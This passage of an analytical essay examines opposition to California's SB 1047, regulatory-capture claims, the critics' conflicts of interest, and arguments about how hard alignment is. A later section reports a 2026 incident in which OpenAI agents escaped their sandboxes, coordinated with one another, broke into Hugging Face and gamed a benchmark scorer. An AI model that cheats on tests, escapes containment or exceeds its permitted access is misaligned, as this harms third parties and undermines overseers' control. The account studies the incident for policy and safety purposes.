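The prediction fails for Google and OpenAI and holds only partly for Anthropic. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic asked lawmakers to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes, remove enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred, and drop plans for a Frontier Model Division, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). These changes would have reduced the bill's burden on every covered developer, including Meta. A company that hoped to use the bill against open models would have had more reason to keep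 the division and the early enforcement.

After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It still worried about overly broad enforcement and extensive reporting duties (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford institute where Li worked, saw the amendments as an attempt to "appease a couple of leading AI companies" that did little for universities and open-source developers. He had a point, because the final text left developers partly responsible for modified copies of their models. But the amendments added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which protected small developers who built on other people's work.

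Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, also supported the bill, according to *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*. He may have hoped it would slow his rivals, though it would have covered xAI on the same terms.

Defenders of the capture argument could reply that OpenAI wanted a different law. Altman had proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, and a federal licence might have protected his company better than liability in California. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Wiener replied that the company did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

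The federal bills that OpenAI endorsed in the letter do not look like attempts to exclude competitors. One supported the government's AI Safety Institute, another would have given more people access to resources for AI research, and a third was about education. Altman's 2023 proposal may still have been such an attempt, since a company can call for licensing in general terms and then resist the first bill with real penalties. But the record shows that closed developers were not behind SB 1047.

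Companies can also shape rules to their advantage by weakening or defeating them, and this was common in 2024. Transformer found that the major AI companies, including Anthropic, either lobbied against SB 1047 or belonged to trade groups that did, though it noted that a company does not necessarily agree with every position its trade group takes. One such group, Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill gave "the largest players in tech" an unfair advantage. If the largest tech companies among its members believed this, they had little reason to pay for lobbying against the bill. On 28 August the group published a letter, also signed by seven other organisations, asking for a veto (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024).

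The researchers' arguments were useful to these lobbyists. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a leaflet for members of the Assembly, objected to "regulating the technology itself" and asked them to imagine requiring designers of powerful engines to guarantee that nobody would misuse them. Ng had made almost the same comparison with motors. The leaflet also warned that the bill would harm startups and academics. LeCun had said that Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping closed AI companies, and by that standard he and Ng were inadvertently helping Google and OpenAI.

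Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Andreessen co-founded, set up a website with a form letter against the bill, and Y Combinator organised the startups' letter. Both presented the bill as a way for the market leaders to protect themselves. Both also owned stakes in OpenAI, so they had something to gain if the bill did protect it. Their opposition is therefore evidence that they expected no such protection, but only modest evidence, because they had also invested in many smaller companies.

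Garrison Lovely tested a broader form of the capture argument in The Obsolete Newsletter, his publication about the AI industry. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served Big Tech, its chief executives should be spreading it. He found that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company who explicitly said AI could cause extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called such fears "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought them "overhyped".

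This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against the claims of Ng and LeCun, who accused particular companies. Nvidia sells chips to open and closed developers alike, so either theory would predict that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, would dismiss the danger, as he did. Lovely acknowledged that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said AI might cause human extinction, but he also found that Altman and Amodei sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. If they were using fear to win protection from competitors, they would have had more reason to spread it once they had large businesses to protect. A reader of his article suggested a self-interested motive that doesn't involve regulation, which is that Altman might have used the danger to attract money and staff, then played it down when it became inconvenient.

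California's 2025 transparency bill, SB 53, divided the industry in a similar way. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic supported the bill, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other business groups asked for amendments. Anthropic's support is consistent with the capture argument, but a law that requires developers to publish safety plans gives the company little protection from open competitors.

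### LeCun's accusations against Anthropic

LeCun has increasingly directed the charge at Anthropic. In November 2025 the company reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for regulation. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, LeCun thought Anthropic was using dubious studies to frighten legislators into restricting open models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, had accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

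At VivaTech in June 2026, LeCun went further and claimed that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In an interview published on 1 October, he called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also said that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", referring to followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement that gives great weight to risks to humanity's survival. In the same interview, he described regulatory capture as a greater worry than extinction (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). In his November post accusing Amodei of exaggerating AI's dangers, he also said that Amodei wanted to "stay in control" and had left OpenAI because he would not have had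 control there, NDTV reported.

These accusations do not fit together easily, because someone who exaggerates warnings to keep control probably doesn't believe them, as a deluded person would. LeCun also told Forlini that warnings of extinction were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which makes them an odd choice for a company seeking profit, unless it expects to gain more from regulation than it loses in customers. LeCun's claims are easiest to reconcile if Amodei sincerely distrusts other people with powerful AI and wants control for that reason. In that case, his motive would not be commercial, and answering him would mean showing that his fears are mistaken.

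LeCun's evidence mostly supports this reading. He pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views. If LeCun is right about the movement's influence, it suggests conviction more than greed. LeCun also traced Amodei's warnings back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded.

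Amodei had already denied seeking a ban on open models. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, both open and closed, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). The company also wants tighter export controls on chips for China and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another developer's model. As of 25 November, Amodei had not publicly replied to LeCun's latest post.

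Critics can accept Amodei's denial and still expect his proposals to help his company, because open developers cannot give the same guarantees as closed ones. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared this to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process that generic drugs could not pass. The comparison is imperfect because most open models, unlike generic drugs, are not copies of something regulators have already approved.

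Anthropic's commercial interest is clearest in its demand for action against distillation. Stopping competitors from copying its models would benefit the company even if the copies were harmless. Its demand for tests is harder to interpret, since Anthropic's own models would also have to pass them and the government could block any that failed.

Sacks made a different accusation in September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for the industry to slow down. He told their companies to do so without asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Companies that agree to limit what they produce can keep prices high, so officials should look closely at any such exemption. Sacks wanted to discipline developers through product liability instead of an approval process. Howard, Li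 and Ng had opposed SB 1047 partly because of the liability it would impose, so critics who share the suspicion of capture do not necessarily want the same rules.

The money at stake has also grown. Faisal reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 with an $81 billion share offering, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* called its stock market debut record-setting. Investors now have a direct interest in whether businesses pay for Claude or use a free model.

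### The opponents' interests in 2024

All five of the bill's best-known opponents among researchers had a professional or financial interest in AI companies.

| Researcher | Interest in 2024 | How SB 1047 might have affected it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | Directly, because Meta would have had duties for any covered model it published |
| Li | Co-founder of World Labs, an AI startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz | Indirectly, through access to other companies' models and the value of its investor's other companies |
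| Ng | Head of AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies | Indirectly, if those companies had fewer open models to build on |
| Stoica | Co-founder of Databricks and Anyscale, which sell software for data and AI | Indirectly, through customers who use open models; directly if either trained a covered model |
| Howard | Co-founder of Answer.AI, a small research company | Indirectly, through access to open models |

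LeCun had the most direct conflict because his employer published the leading American open models and lobbied against the bill. Li's interest was less direct but attracted attention because of her investor. Pillay and Booth (2024), in *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill*, noted that Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's fiercest opponents, had funded World Labs, her new $1 billion company. That valuation does not mean World Labs was about to spend $100 million training one model, the minimum for any duties under the bill.

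After the veto, Ng thanked Andreessen and Roelof Botha, whom he called "legendary investors", in his letter *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He also warned in it that talk of speculative risks left room for lobbying that could "enrich a small number of people". Investors who helped defeat the bill could also gain from its defeat, so the warning applies to his allies too.

Disclosure is a separate problem. LeCun and Stoica left out their company positions when they signed the veto letter. Those positions were public knowledge, but a governor's aide reading the signatures would have seen only their academic affiliations.

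### The supporters' interests

The most specific allegation about a supporter concerned Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill. Critics said Hendrycks could profit from a law that required tests and audits because he had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing the safety of AI models. In July 2024 he announced that he would give up his shares and continue as an unpaid adviser. That removed most of the financial conflict but didn't settle the question of why he had co-founded the company.

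Other supporters had interests too. Anthropic staff who signed the statement in favour worked for a company that might have gained from weaker competitors, while signatories at Google, Meta and OpenAI disagreed with their employers. Organisations that study catastrophic risk find it easier to raise money when donors are worried about catastrophe. Bengio and Russell led AI research groups, and a law that required better safety tests could have brought such groups more funding. These interests are smaller than Meta's, but people can care about their research programmes as much as their salaries.

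### What a conflict of interest can show

A financial interest makes a person's word less informative. Suppose a company dislikes regulation and would complain about nine in ten harmful bills and eight in ten harmless ones. If a bill is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, the company's complaint raises the chance that it is harmful from 50 to only 53 percent. A complaint from an independent expert who would object to nine in ten harmful bills but only two in ten harmless ones would raise the chance to 82 percent. Lawmakers learn very little from the company's complaint, but it is not evidence that the bill is harmless.

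The opponents' financial interests affect some of their claims much more than others. Nobody outside Meta could verify how much legal risk it would accept before it stopped publishing models, so its prediction deserved much less weight. Anyone can check the premises of Ng's argument about electric motors without knowing anything about AI Fund. As Lovely wrote, "conflicts alone aren't discrediting", and people should judge arguments on their merits.

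Stoica had an interest in the outcome, but his main prediction can be checked against later events. He told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models were already Chinese, according to Chatbot Arena, a ranking he had helped devise. The bill failed, but by June 2026 French Tech Journal still described the open frontier as belonging to Chinese laboratories. Passing the bill might have made this happen sooner, but it was clearly not necessary.

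A financial interest can also follow from a belief, as when engineers who admire open software start companies that depend on it, or researchers who fear AI join laboratories that promise caution. Timing can help show which came first. Stoica's research group at Berkeley developed Apache Spark, a free tool for processing large amounts of data, before he and his colleagues founded Databricks on it. His support for open software therefore predates the company, although data-processing software carries none of the risks that SB 1047 addressed. Howard published his essay against licensing in July 2023, some months before he co-founded Answer.AI.

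Timing is less helpful for the others. Ng was dismissing fears of evil AI in 2015, before AI Fund existed, but he was working for the Chinese search company Baidu at the time. Li urged President Biden to invest in public AI research before her company, World Labs, was founded, and such investment would do little for the company. But her essay on developer liability came after the founding. By the same test, Musk had been warning about AI for years before he started xAI.

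LeCun was already working for Facebook, now Meta, in 2014. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting that year to persuade him to tone down his warnings about extinction, and brought LeCun and other researchers as support. LeCun's views have not softened since he left Meta at the end of 2025, which suggests that his job there did not produce them. He still has a financial interest in the debate, because his new company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to the language models that Anthropic sells. Smith (2025) reported that AMI Labs was seeking investment at a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it had launched.

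## Low estimates of alignment difficulty

LeCun's new company is a bet that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, today's frontier models are less dangerous than their makers claim, however hard alignment turns out to be. Four different beliefs can lower a person's estimate of the risk:

1. Alignment is easy, so developers can get capable systems to do what they intend.
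2. Dangerous capabilities are still far off.
3. Current methods will never produce those capabilities, though other methods might.
4. Misuse adds little to the risk that people already face.

Someone who expects dangerous AI to take decades, or to need an invention nobody has made yet, can still think that controlling it will be very hard, so these beliefs are not low estimates of alignment difficulty. The table sorts what the five best-known opponents of SB 1047 have said.

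| Researcher | How hard alignment is | How close dangerous systems are | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Built-in guardrails can keep future systems safe | Language models are a dead end, but another design might surpass people within a decade | Current models mostly repeat existing knowledge, and developers can train them not to give dangerous answers |
| Ng | A model able to wipe people out would know that it should not | In 2015, too distant to work on | A bioweapon would remain very hard to make |
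| Howard | No estimate | No forecast, though his main argument supposes that AI becomes extremely powerful | Accepts that some people will misuse open models |
| Li | No estimate | Co-signed a paper that expected riskier models soon | No estimate |
| Stoica | No estimate | Co-signed the same paper | No estimate |

Howard, Li and Stoica argued against the bill without saying how hard they think alignment is. The technical case for optimism therefore comes from LeCun, Ng and Quintin Pope, a less famous opponent who co-wrote the essay "AI is easy to control".

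### LeCun's guardrails and the jet engine

In June 2023 LeCun told reporters there was "no question" that AI would surpass human intelligence, according to BANG Showbiz's *'Godfather of AI' plays down fears over technology's treat to humanity*. But he called the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". People often want power over others, but he sees no reason why a machine would unless somebody designed it to.

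He calls his proposed systems objective-driven. Such a system has a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action, and an objective, which scores that result by how well it completes the task. It also has guardrails, which are conditions its designers fix in advance. The system compares many plans, discards those whose predicted results break a guardrail, and carries out the one that scores best among the rest.

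Suppose a robot has to carry coffee across a crowded room, and the quickest route would knock over a child. A guardrail that limits how much force the robot can apply to a person rules out this route before the robot moves. A language model has no built-in step like this. It produces text one fragment at a time, and safety training makes dangerous fragments less likely but doesn't rule them out.

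AMI Labs is developing the world model with a method called Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which predicts an abstract summary of a scene and leaves out details that nobody could guess, such as the colour of a carpet outside the picture.

LeCun's design would solve part of the alignment problem, because developers could state some limits, or guardrails, directly instead of relying on training to teach them. But a guardrail checks only the predicted result, which may be wrong. Someone also has to define each guardrail in terms the machine can measure, which is fairly easy for a limit on the force of a robot's arm and much harder for a rule against deceiving people.

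Better planning makes both problems worse, so a guardrail that works in a weak system may fail in a stronger one. Suppose 1 percent of possible plans are harmful and the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. A system that compares 1,000 plans will consider about ten harmful ones, and there is only a 1 percent chance that any gets through. If it compares a million plans, about ten harmful ones will get through. If breaking the rules is a shortcut to the objective, one of those ten may well score best, and the system will then choose it.

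LeCun argues that engineers will find and fix such faults as they go. In 2023 he compared the worry about human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. He noted that turbojets "were eventually made incredibly reliable and safe". According to the Korean news site iNews24, he repeated the comparison in Seoul in October 2026 and said that, with appropriate safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear.

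Jet engines show that engineers can make a dangerous machine safe, but doing so took decades of tests and accident investigations. Authorities also had to approve new engines, and in June 2026 Amodei cited aircraft in arguing for mandatory AI testing. LeCun's condition about safety standards does not specify who would set them or whether they would be compulsory.

The comparison with engines is weakest on testing. An engine runs the same way whether or not anybody is measuring it, so a long run on a test stand is good evidence of how it will behave in flight. Frontier models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes their test results less reliable evidence of how they will behave in use. Gradual progress would help a great deal, but only if engineers used the time between models to study each failure and fix its cause.

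### Doubts about language models

In September 2024, LeCun criticized the employees of leading AI companies who had signed a statement supporting SB 1047. Hinton had endorsed the statement the day before. According to VentureBeat, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He attributed this to their "inexperience, naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and their exaggerated idea of their employers' lead.

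He meant the difficulty of making AI more capable. In his post he predicts slow progress, which would be just as consistent with a belief that alignment is very hard. The charge of inexperience also fits some signers badly, since they included Hinton and the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

LeCun had made the same point to Leike that spring. After Leike left OpenAI and called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied that researchers first needed some idea of how to design a system smarter than a house cat. He argued that cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan, and that frontier AI had none of these. The exchange appears in *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale spune că AI rivalizează cu animalele*, a Romanian account of a Wall Street Journal profile.

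He has kept to this view as models improved. At a conference in Geneva in July 2025, he called language models a dead end for human-level AI and said that none of them could plan, according to ITC.ua's *All content on the Internet will be created by AI*. One of his reasons was that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text, however hard the question is. In Paris in September 2026, he again said they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026)). In Seoul the following month, The Korea Times quoted him as saying that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can and that no car drives itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours.

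These limits are real, and anyone who predicted in 2024 that robots would match children within two years was wrong. But the limits are a poor guide to the dangers SB 1047 addressed. Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told KQED that people could support it without finding a robot uprising plausible, because AI might help hackers take down critical infrastructure. That kind of help requires skill with software but not the ability to drive.

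LeCun told an audience in Seoul that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception includes the skills needed for a cyberattack, one of the critical harms in the bill. His argument from the limits of language models is therefore much stronger against the risk of a general takeover than against the bill's clause on attacks on infrastructure.

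It is also less reassuring about the future than it first appears. In Geneva he said he hoped that within a decade researchers would build systems that surpass people in most areas. If a new design does that, the limits of language models will no longer protect anyone, and safety will depend on whether his guardrails work.

### "AI is easy to control"

In late 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Pope and Nora Belrose, another machine learning researcher, published an essay arguing that alignment is easy. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, "a tail risk worth considering". Pope later appeared on Chamber of Progress's list of experts against the bill, though the list does not include his reasons.

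Their main argument compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can influence a child only from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. Developers have much better tools. They can read and change every number in a model, and use gradient descent, which works out how each number contributes to an error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. They also decide what the model sees, and can reset its memory and run the same experiment thousands of times.

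Pope and Belrose thought that gradient descent would remove hidden plans. A model that secretly plotted to kill its developers would be using part of its network for the plot, and training would gradually repurpose that part to improve performance. They also thought that human values are fairly simple for a model to learn, and expected it to learn them before it became capable enough to be dangerous.

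Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He accepted that developers can see and adjust every number in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. But he thought a satisfying explanation of why a model answered "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work, whereas aircraft designers can usually explain why a plane pitches left. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* similarly objects that there is a "huge gap between having the weights and understanding" what happens inside.

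Pope and Belrose's argument doesn't require developers to understand a model, because gradient descent works without that understanding. The more serious problem is that gradient descent removes only behaviour that lowers the score. If a model cheats and the scoring program doesn't detect it, training will reward the cheating and make it more likely. Developers' control therefore depends on how well they can recognise bad behaviour, which becomes harder as models take on work that people cannot easily check.

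Byrnes found much of the essay plausible for systems trained like today's language models. His other main objection was that powerful AI would probably work differently, perhaps by continuing to learn while it thinks, as a brain does. Developers could not repeat an experiment exactly on such a system, because the first attempt would have changed it. He also argued that people keep secret desires for years without their brains erasing them. Belrose has denied that the argument depends on language models, and thinks it holds for any system that developers train with full access to its workings.

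LeCun's optimism is hard to combine with that of Pope and Belrose, because much of the evidence that AI is easy to control comes from language models, and LeCun thinks the systems that matter will be of a different kind. If he is right, Pope and Belrose's experience with chatbots is weaker evidence about the machines he wants to build.

Byrnes also argued that an easy technical solution would not be enough, because some people would not use it. A company might want an AI that pursues profit relentlessly, and a few people would release an uncontrolled system just to see what happened. He therefore thought that nobody who considered the question carefully could put the risk of a catastrophic takeover as low as 1 percent. His own estimate depended on how well careful developers' systems could defend against those of careless developers, which he called very uncertain.

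Pope, by contrast, sees a low estimate of alignment difficulty as a reason to worry more about who controls AI. He has argued that if AI reliably does what its owner wants, it will increase the power of large, centralised organisations, and that regulation can make this better or worse. He has also said that he and others "do not think we are doomed", in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, the funder LeCun blames for spreading alarm, awarded Pope $50,000 for an essay against one of the best-known arguments for that alarm.

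### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Ng's best-known remark on the subject dates from 2015, when he said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle Mars and overcrowd it, but nobody had yet set foot there, so he saw no way to work on the problem productively.

The comparison implies that alignment research in 2015 was too early to be useful, because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. It leaves open how hard the problem would be once such AI existed. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. He argued that companies were already trying to build very capable AI, so preparation was part of the job. His version fits 2026 better, since laboratories now train agents that work for days at a time.

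Ng tested GPT-4 by giving it a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, asking it to reduce carbon emissions and telling it that humans were the main cause of them. GPT-4 never used the function, however he phrased the request, and it suggested measures such as a publicity campaign. In December 2023, Ng concluded that an accidental catastrophe of this kind was extremely unlikely, and argued that an AI smart enough to wipe people out would also be smart enough to know that it shouldn't.

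The experiment is evidence against an old fear about alignment, that a machine given a goal will interpret it too literally to recognise what people obviously don't want. GPT-4 recognised that nobody wants a nuclear war. But the test used an extreme and obvious crime, and a model that refuses it may still take smaller forbidden steps when they help it finish a task. Ng's argument also assumes that a model will do what it should if it can identify what that is, and the events of July 2026 tested this assumption.

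### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they said it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

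On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

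Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* puts the share of impossible tasks at 30 to 40 percent. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the codes without using the intended flaws, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject the answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report also linked the cheating to tasks the models thought were impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

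The agents' written reasoning is the most important evidence about Ng's argument. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase, more than 90 percent soon took part. A model might still refuse to kill people, but these agents' knowledge of right and wrong did not control their behaviour in the way Ng's argument requires.

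The attack also counts against LeCun's 2025 statement that no language model could plan. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work to more agents. Some accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. LeCun could reply that the agents were working with software, where he expects language models to do well, and that none of this required understanding the physical world. That would defend his theory of intelligence, but he would be conceding that a system can be dangerous without meeting his standard for intelligence.

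The evidence on Pope and Belrose's view is mixed. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reported that agents had already used message boards during training in May, about seven weeks before the breach. OpenAI removed the earlier messages, but according to Social Europe, training had reinforced the behaviour, so the agents rebuilt the system from scratch. If so, the training procedure that Pope and Belrose expected to remove bad behaviour had strengthened it, because the behaviour helped the agents succeed.

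On the other hand, the agents were only trying to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. They planned their cheating in readable reasoning and seemed to make no effort to disguise it. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, wrote that the agents tried to fool the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Developers could have caught them by reading the reasoning in time, which supports the view that today's systems are still fairly easy to study.

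Similar failures have occurred elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These incidents make it hard to attribute the problem to one company's carelessness. They don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many millions of runs went well.

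### Leaky sandboxes or misaligned agents

LeCun said in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about incidents of this kind and wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many laboratories don't understand cybersecurity and that such incidents are "totally preventable".

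Other people with no stake in his dispute with Anthropic have made similar points. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it," and added that its way out was to cheat. Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that early reactions had repeated the industry's own story about how powerful the agents were.

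Bengio saw the same events as a failure of alignment. He wrote that agents were willing to cheat and deceive to pursue unintended goals, as researchers had already seen in controlled tests, and called the attack a "wake-up call" (The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gave her personal view, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that she thought might be the last such warning.

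LeCun is right that the containment was poor, and nobody disputes that a better sandbox would have stopped this attack. But he is wrong that the agents did exactly what they were asked, if he means that they followed their instructions. Their task in ExploitGym was to use particular flaws, and they knew that breaking into another company was outside it. They were pursuing a passing score. If LeCun means only that they pursued the goal their developers had set, he is describing the alignment problem much as Russell does.

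An essay in Social Europe makes the most careful argument that the agents acted out of obedience. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals and proposes refusing a task as a simple test of it. It concludes that the agents had no agency because they broke out only to serve the goal they had been given. But the essay also reports that a minority refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical. One of them wrote that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away, according to a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong. The agents that refused were in the same kind of sandbox as those that joined, so flaws in the sandbox cannot explain the difference.

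Whether better sandboxes would be enough depends on how the agents' skill grows. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a hole in its sandbox. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent (1 − 0.999^1200), and if the agents can communicate, one success is enough for all of them. Engineers can close the holes they discover, but more capable agents will find holes that the engineers missed. For this reason, researchers have warned that improved security alone will not prevent similar incidents (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)).

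Experiments could distinguish between the two explanations better than further argument about the word "rogue". The useful measure is how often agents try to escape, because counting only successful escapes would miss the attempts that a strong sandbox blocks.

| Experiment | Expected result if agents only lacked good tasks and clear limits | Expected result if agents are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
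| Give agents only tasks they can solve | Attempts to escape almost stop | Attempts continue wherever cheating is easier than the task |
| Forbid all outside access in plain words | Agents obey | Some agents break the rule when it stands between them and a passing score |
| Repair the sandbox, then test stronger models in it | Stronger models try no more often | Stronger models keep trying and find new weaknesses |
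| Retrain the model without rewarding cheating | Little changes, because the cause was the test | Attempts become rarer, because training was the cause |

The existing evidence is mixed. The role of impossible tasks supports LeCun, since agents that could have passed honestly would have had less reason to cheat, but the agents knew they were doing wrong, which supports Bengio. If retraining alone stopped the behaviour, the cause would have been misalignment, but Pope and Belrose could fairly say that developers had corrected it easily.

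Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objected to describing AI systems as reckless agents. In her response to Bengio, she argued that a system's deceptive behaviour is evidence about its developer's testing and safeguards. She thought talk of what a model "wants" makes such incidents look inevitable and directs attention to technical research. Blaming the company leads instead to duties to test before release, report incidents and pay for foreseeable harm. LeCun's description of the attack as preventable is closer to Dignum's view than to Bengio's, but it gives lawmakers a reason to impose some of the duties LeCun opposed in 2024.

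Outsiders cannot yet run the most informative experiments on the model mainly responsible for the attack, an unreleased OpenAI model that accounted for roughly 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI deactivated it after the attack and restricted access even for its own researchers. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts but could not ask the model any new questions. They also relied on other OpenAI models to read the transcripts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack. At least one of the resulting summaries understated how deceptive an agent had been.

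## What the opponents said about later and lighter laws

Almost as soon as he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, to help California decide what to do instead. She led a working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Their report led to a much lighter law, SB 53, while other states and Congress worked on their own frontier AI bills. SB 53 left out much of what the opponents had attacked, so a critic's reaction to it suggests whether they had objected mainly to the parts that were dropped or to something that remained. Several of the critics have made no known comment on it.

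### The working group's report

The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in March 2025, received more than 60 submissions about it, and released the final version on 17 June. The report did not argue for or against any bill. People from both sides of the 2024 dispute took part. Joseph Gonzalez, who had told Newsom that SB 1047 would kill open-source development, was a senior adviser. Stoica and Narayanan reviewed the draft, as did Bengio and Lessig. Reviewers do not necessarily agree with what they review, so their role is weak evidence of what Stoica and Narayanan thought of the recommendations.

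The group's principle was "trust but verify". It argued that developers know their models best and should publish what they know, but that outsiders should be able to check it. An index of 14 major developers had shown in 2024 that they published little, with average scores of 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15 percent for disclosing the effects of their models in use. The group wanted more openness about where training data comes from, how developers protect their weights, and how they test models before release.

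It also called third-party assessment essential, because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their own models. Many companies' terms of service let them ban researchers who look for safety flaws, so the group favoured legal protection for such research. It suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report a serious danger even when the company has broken no law. It modelled incident reporting on systems in fields such as aviation and medicine. Developers would have to report certain harms, and users could report them voluntarily. The list of harms would be short at first so that officials would not be overwhelmed with reports.

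The group's advice on thresholds partly answered Ng, who wanted rules to become stricter as an application reached more people. The group thought measuring a model's effects on society was promising, but nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know. A developer can, however, estimate a model's computing power before training starts. The group suggested using computing power as a simple first filter but advised against using it alone, since it predicts risk poorly. It also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model.

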